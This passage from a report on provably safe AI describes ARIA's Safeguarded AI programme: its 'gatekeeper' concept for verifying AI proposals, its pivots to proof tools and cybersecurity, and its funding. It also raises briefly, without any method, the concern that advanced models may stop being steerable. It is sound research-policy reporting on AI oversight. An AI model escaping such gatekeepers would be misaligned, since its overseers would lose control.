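The claim that a system will cause no harm is therefore believable only if the system is narrow and people can measure its surroundings and define the harm. A pump controller may meet these conditions, but a general AI system that can talk to people, write programs and use the internet does not, and nobody has shown how it could. Some researchers argue that people would get no second attempt with such a system. If they are right, a proof is more desirable, but it is no easier to find.

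### What ARIA now pays for

The largest test of these ideas in this report is Safeguarded AI, a British government programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees of safety. Ammann, who directs the programme, says success was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies what the AI proposes before anyone acts on it.

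ARIA has since changed course twice. It had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the same abilities. ARIA stopped selecting a recipient and put the money into tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

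ARIA then cancelled the next round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had hoped to offer a safer way to use powerful AI than an open chat service, but this relied on an assumption ARIA now considers false, that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

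The whole programme has £59 million, of which £22 million is for eight projects that use AI to help verify real software and hardware. These range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones. Donaldson's Keystone is also part of the programme's cybersecurity work. Under a separate call for proposals on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, teams will work in eight-week stages, and a partner organisation will test each verified system by attacking it.

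ARIA changed course for reasons other than a failed proof, so its decision is not evidence that guaranteed safe AI is impossible. But most of the new projects are about whether software is correct, and will reveal little about whether anyone can prove an AI system harmless. Research on that question continues on a smaller scale. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work at Oxford on certifying AI agents in the world, and several teams are designing mathematical languages for world models. Ammann hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, though the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

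The programme also depends partly on the AI systems it uses, because they will help people write the world models and specifications, and a proof checker can't establish whether those are right. Ammann says it is an open question whether the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.
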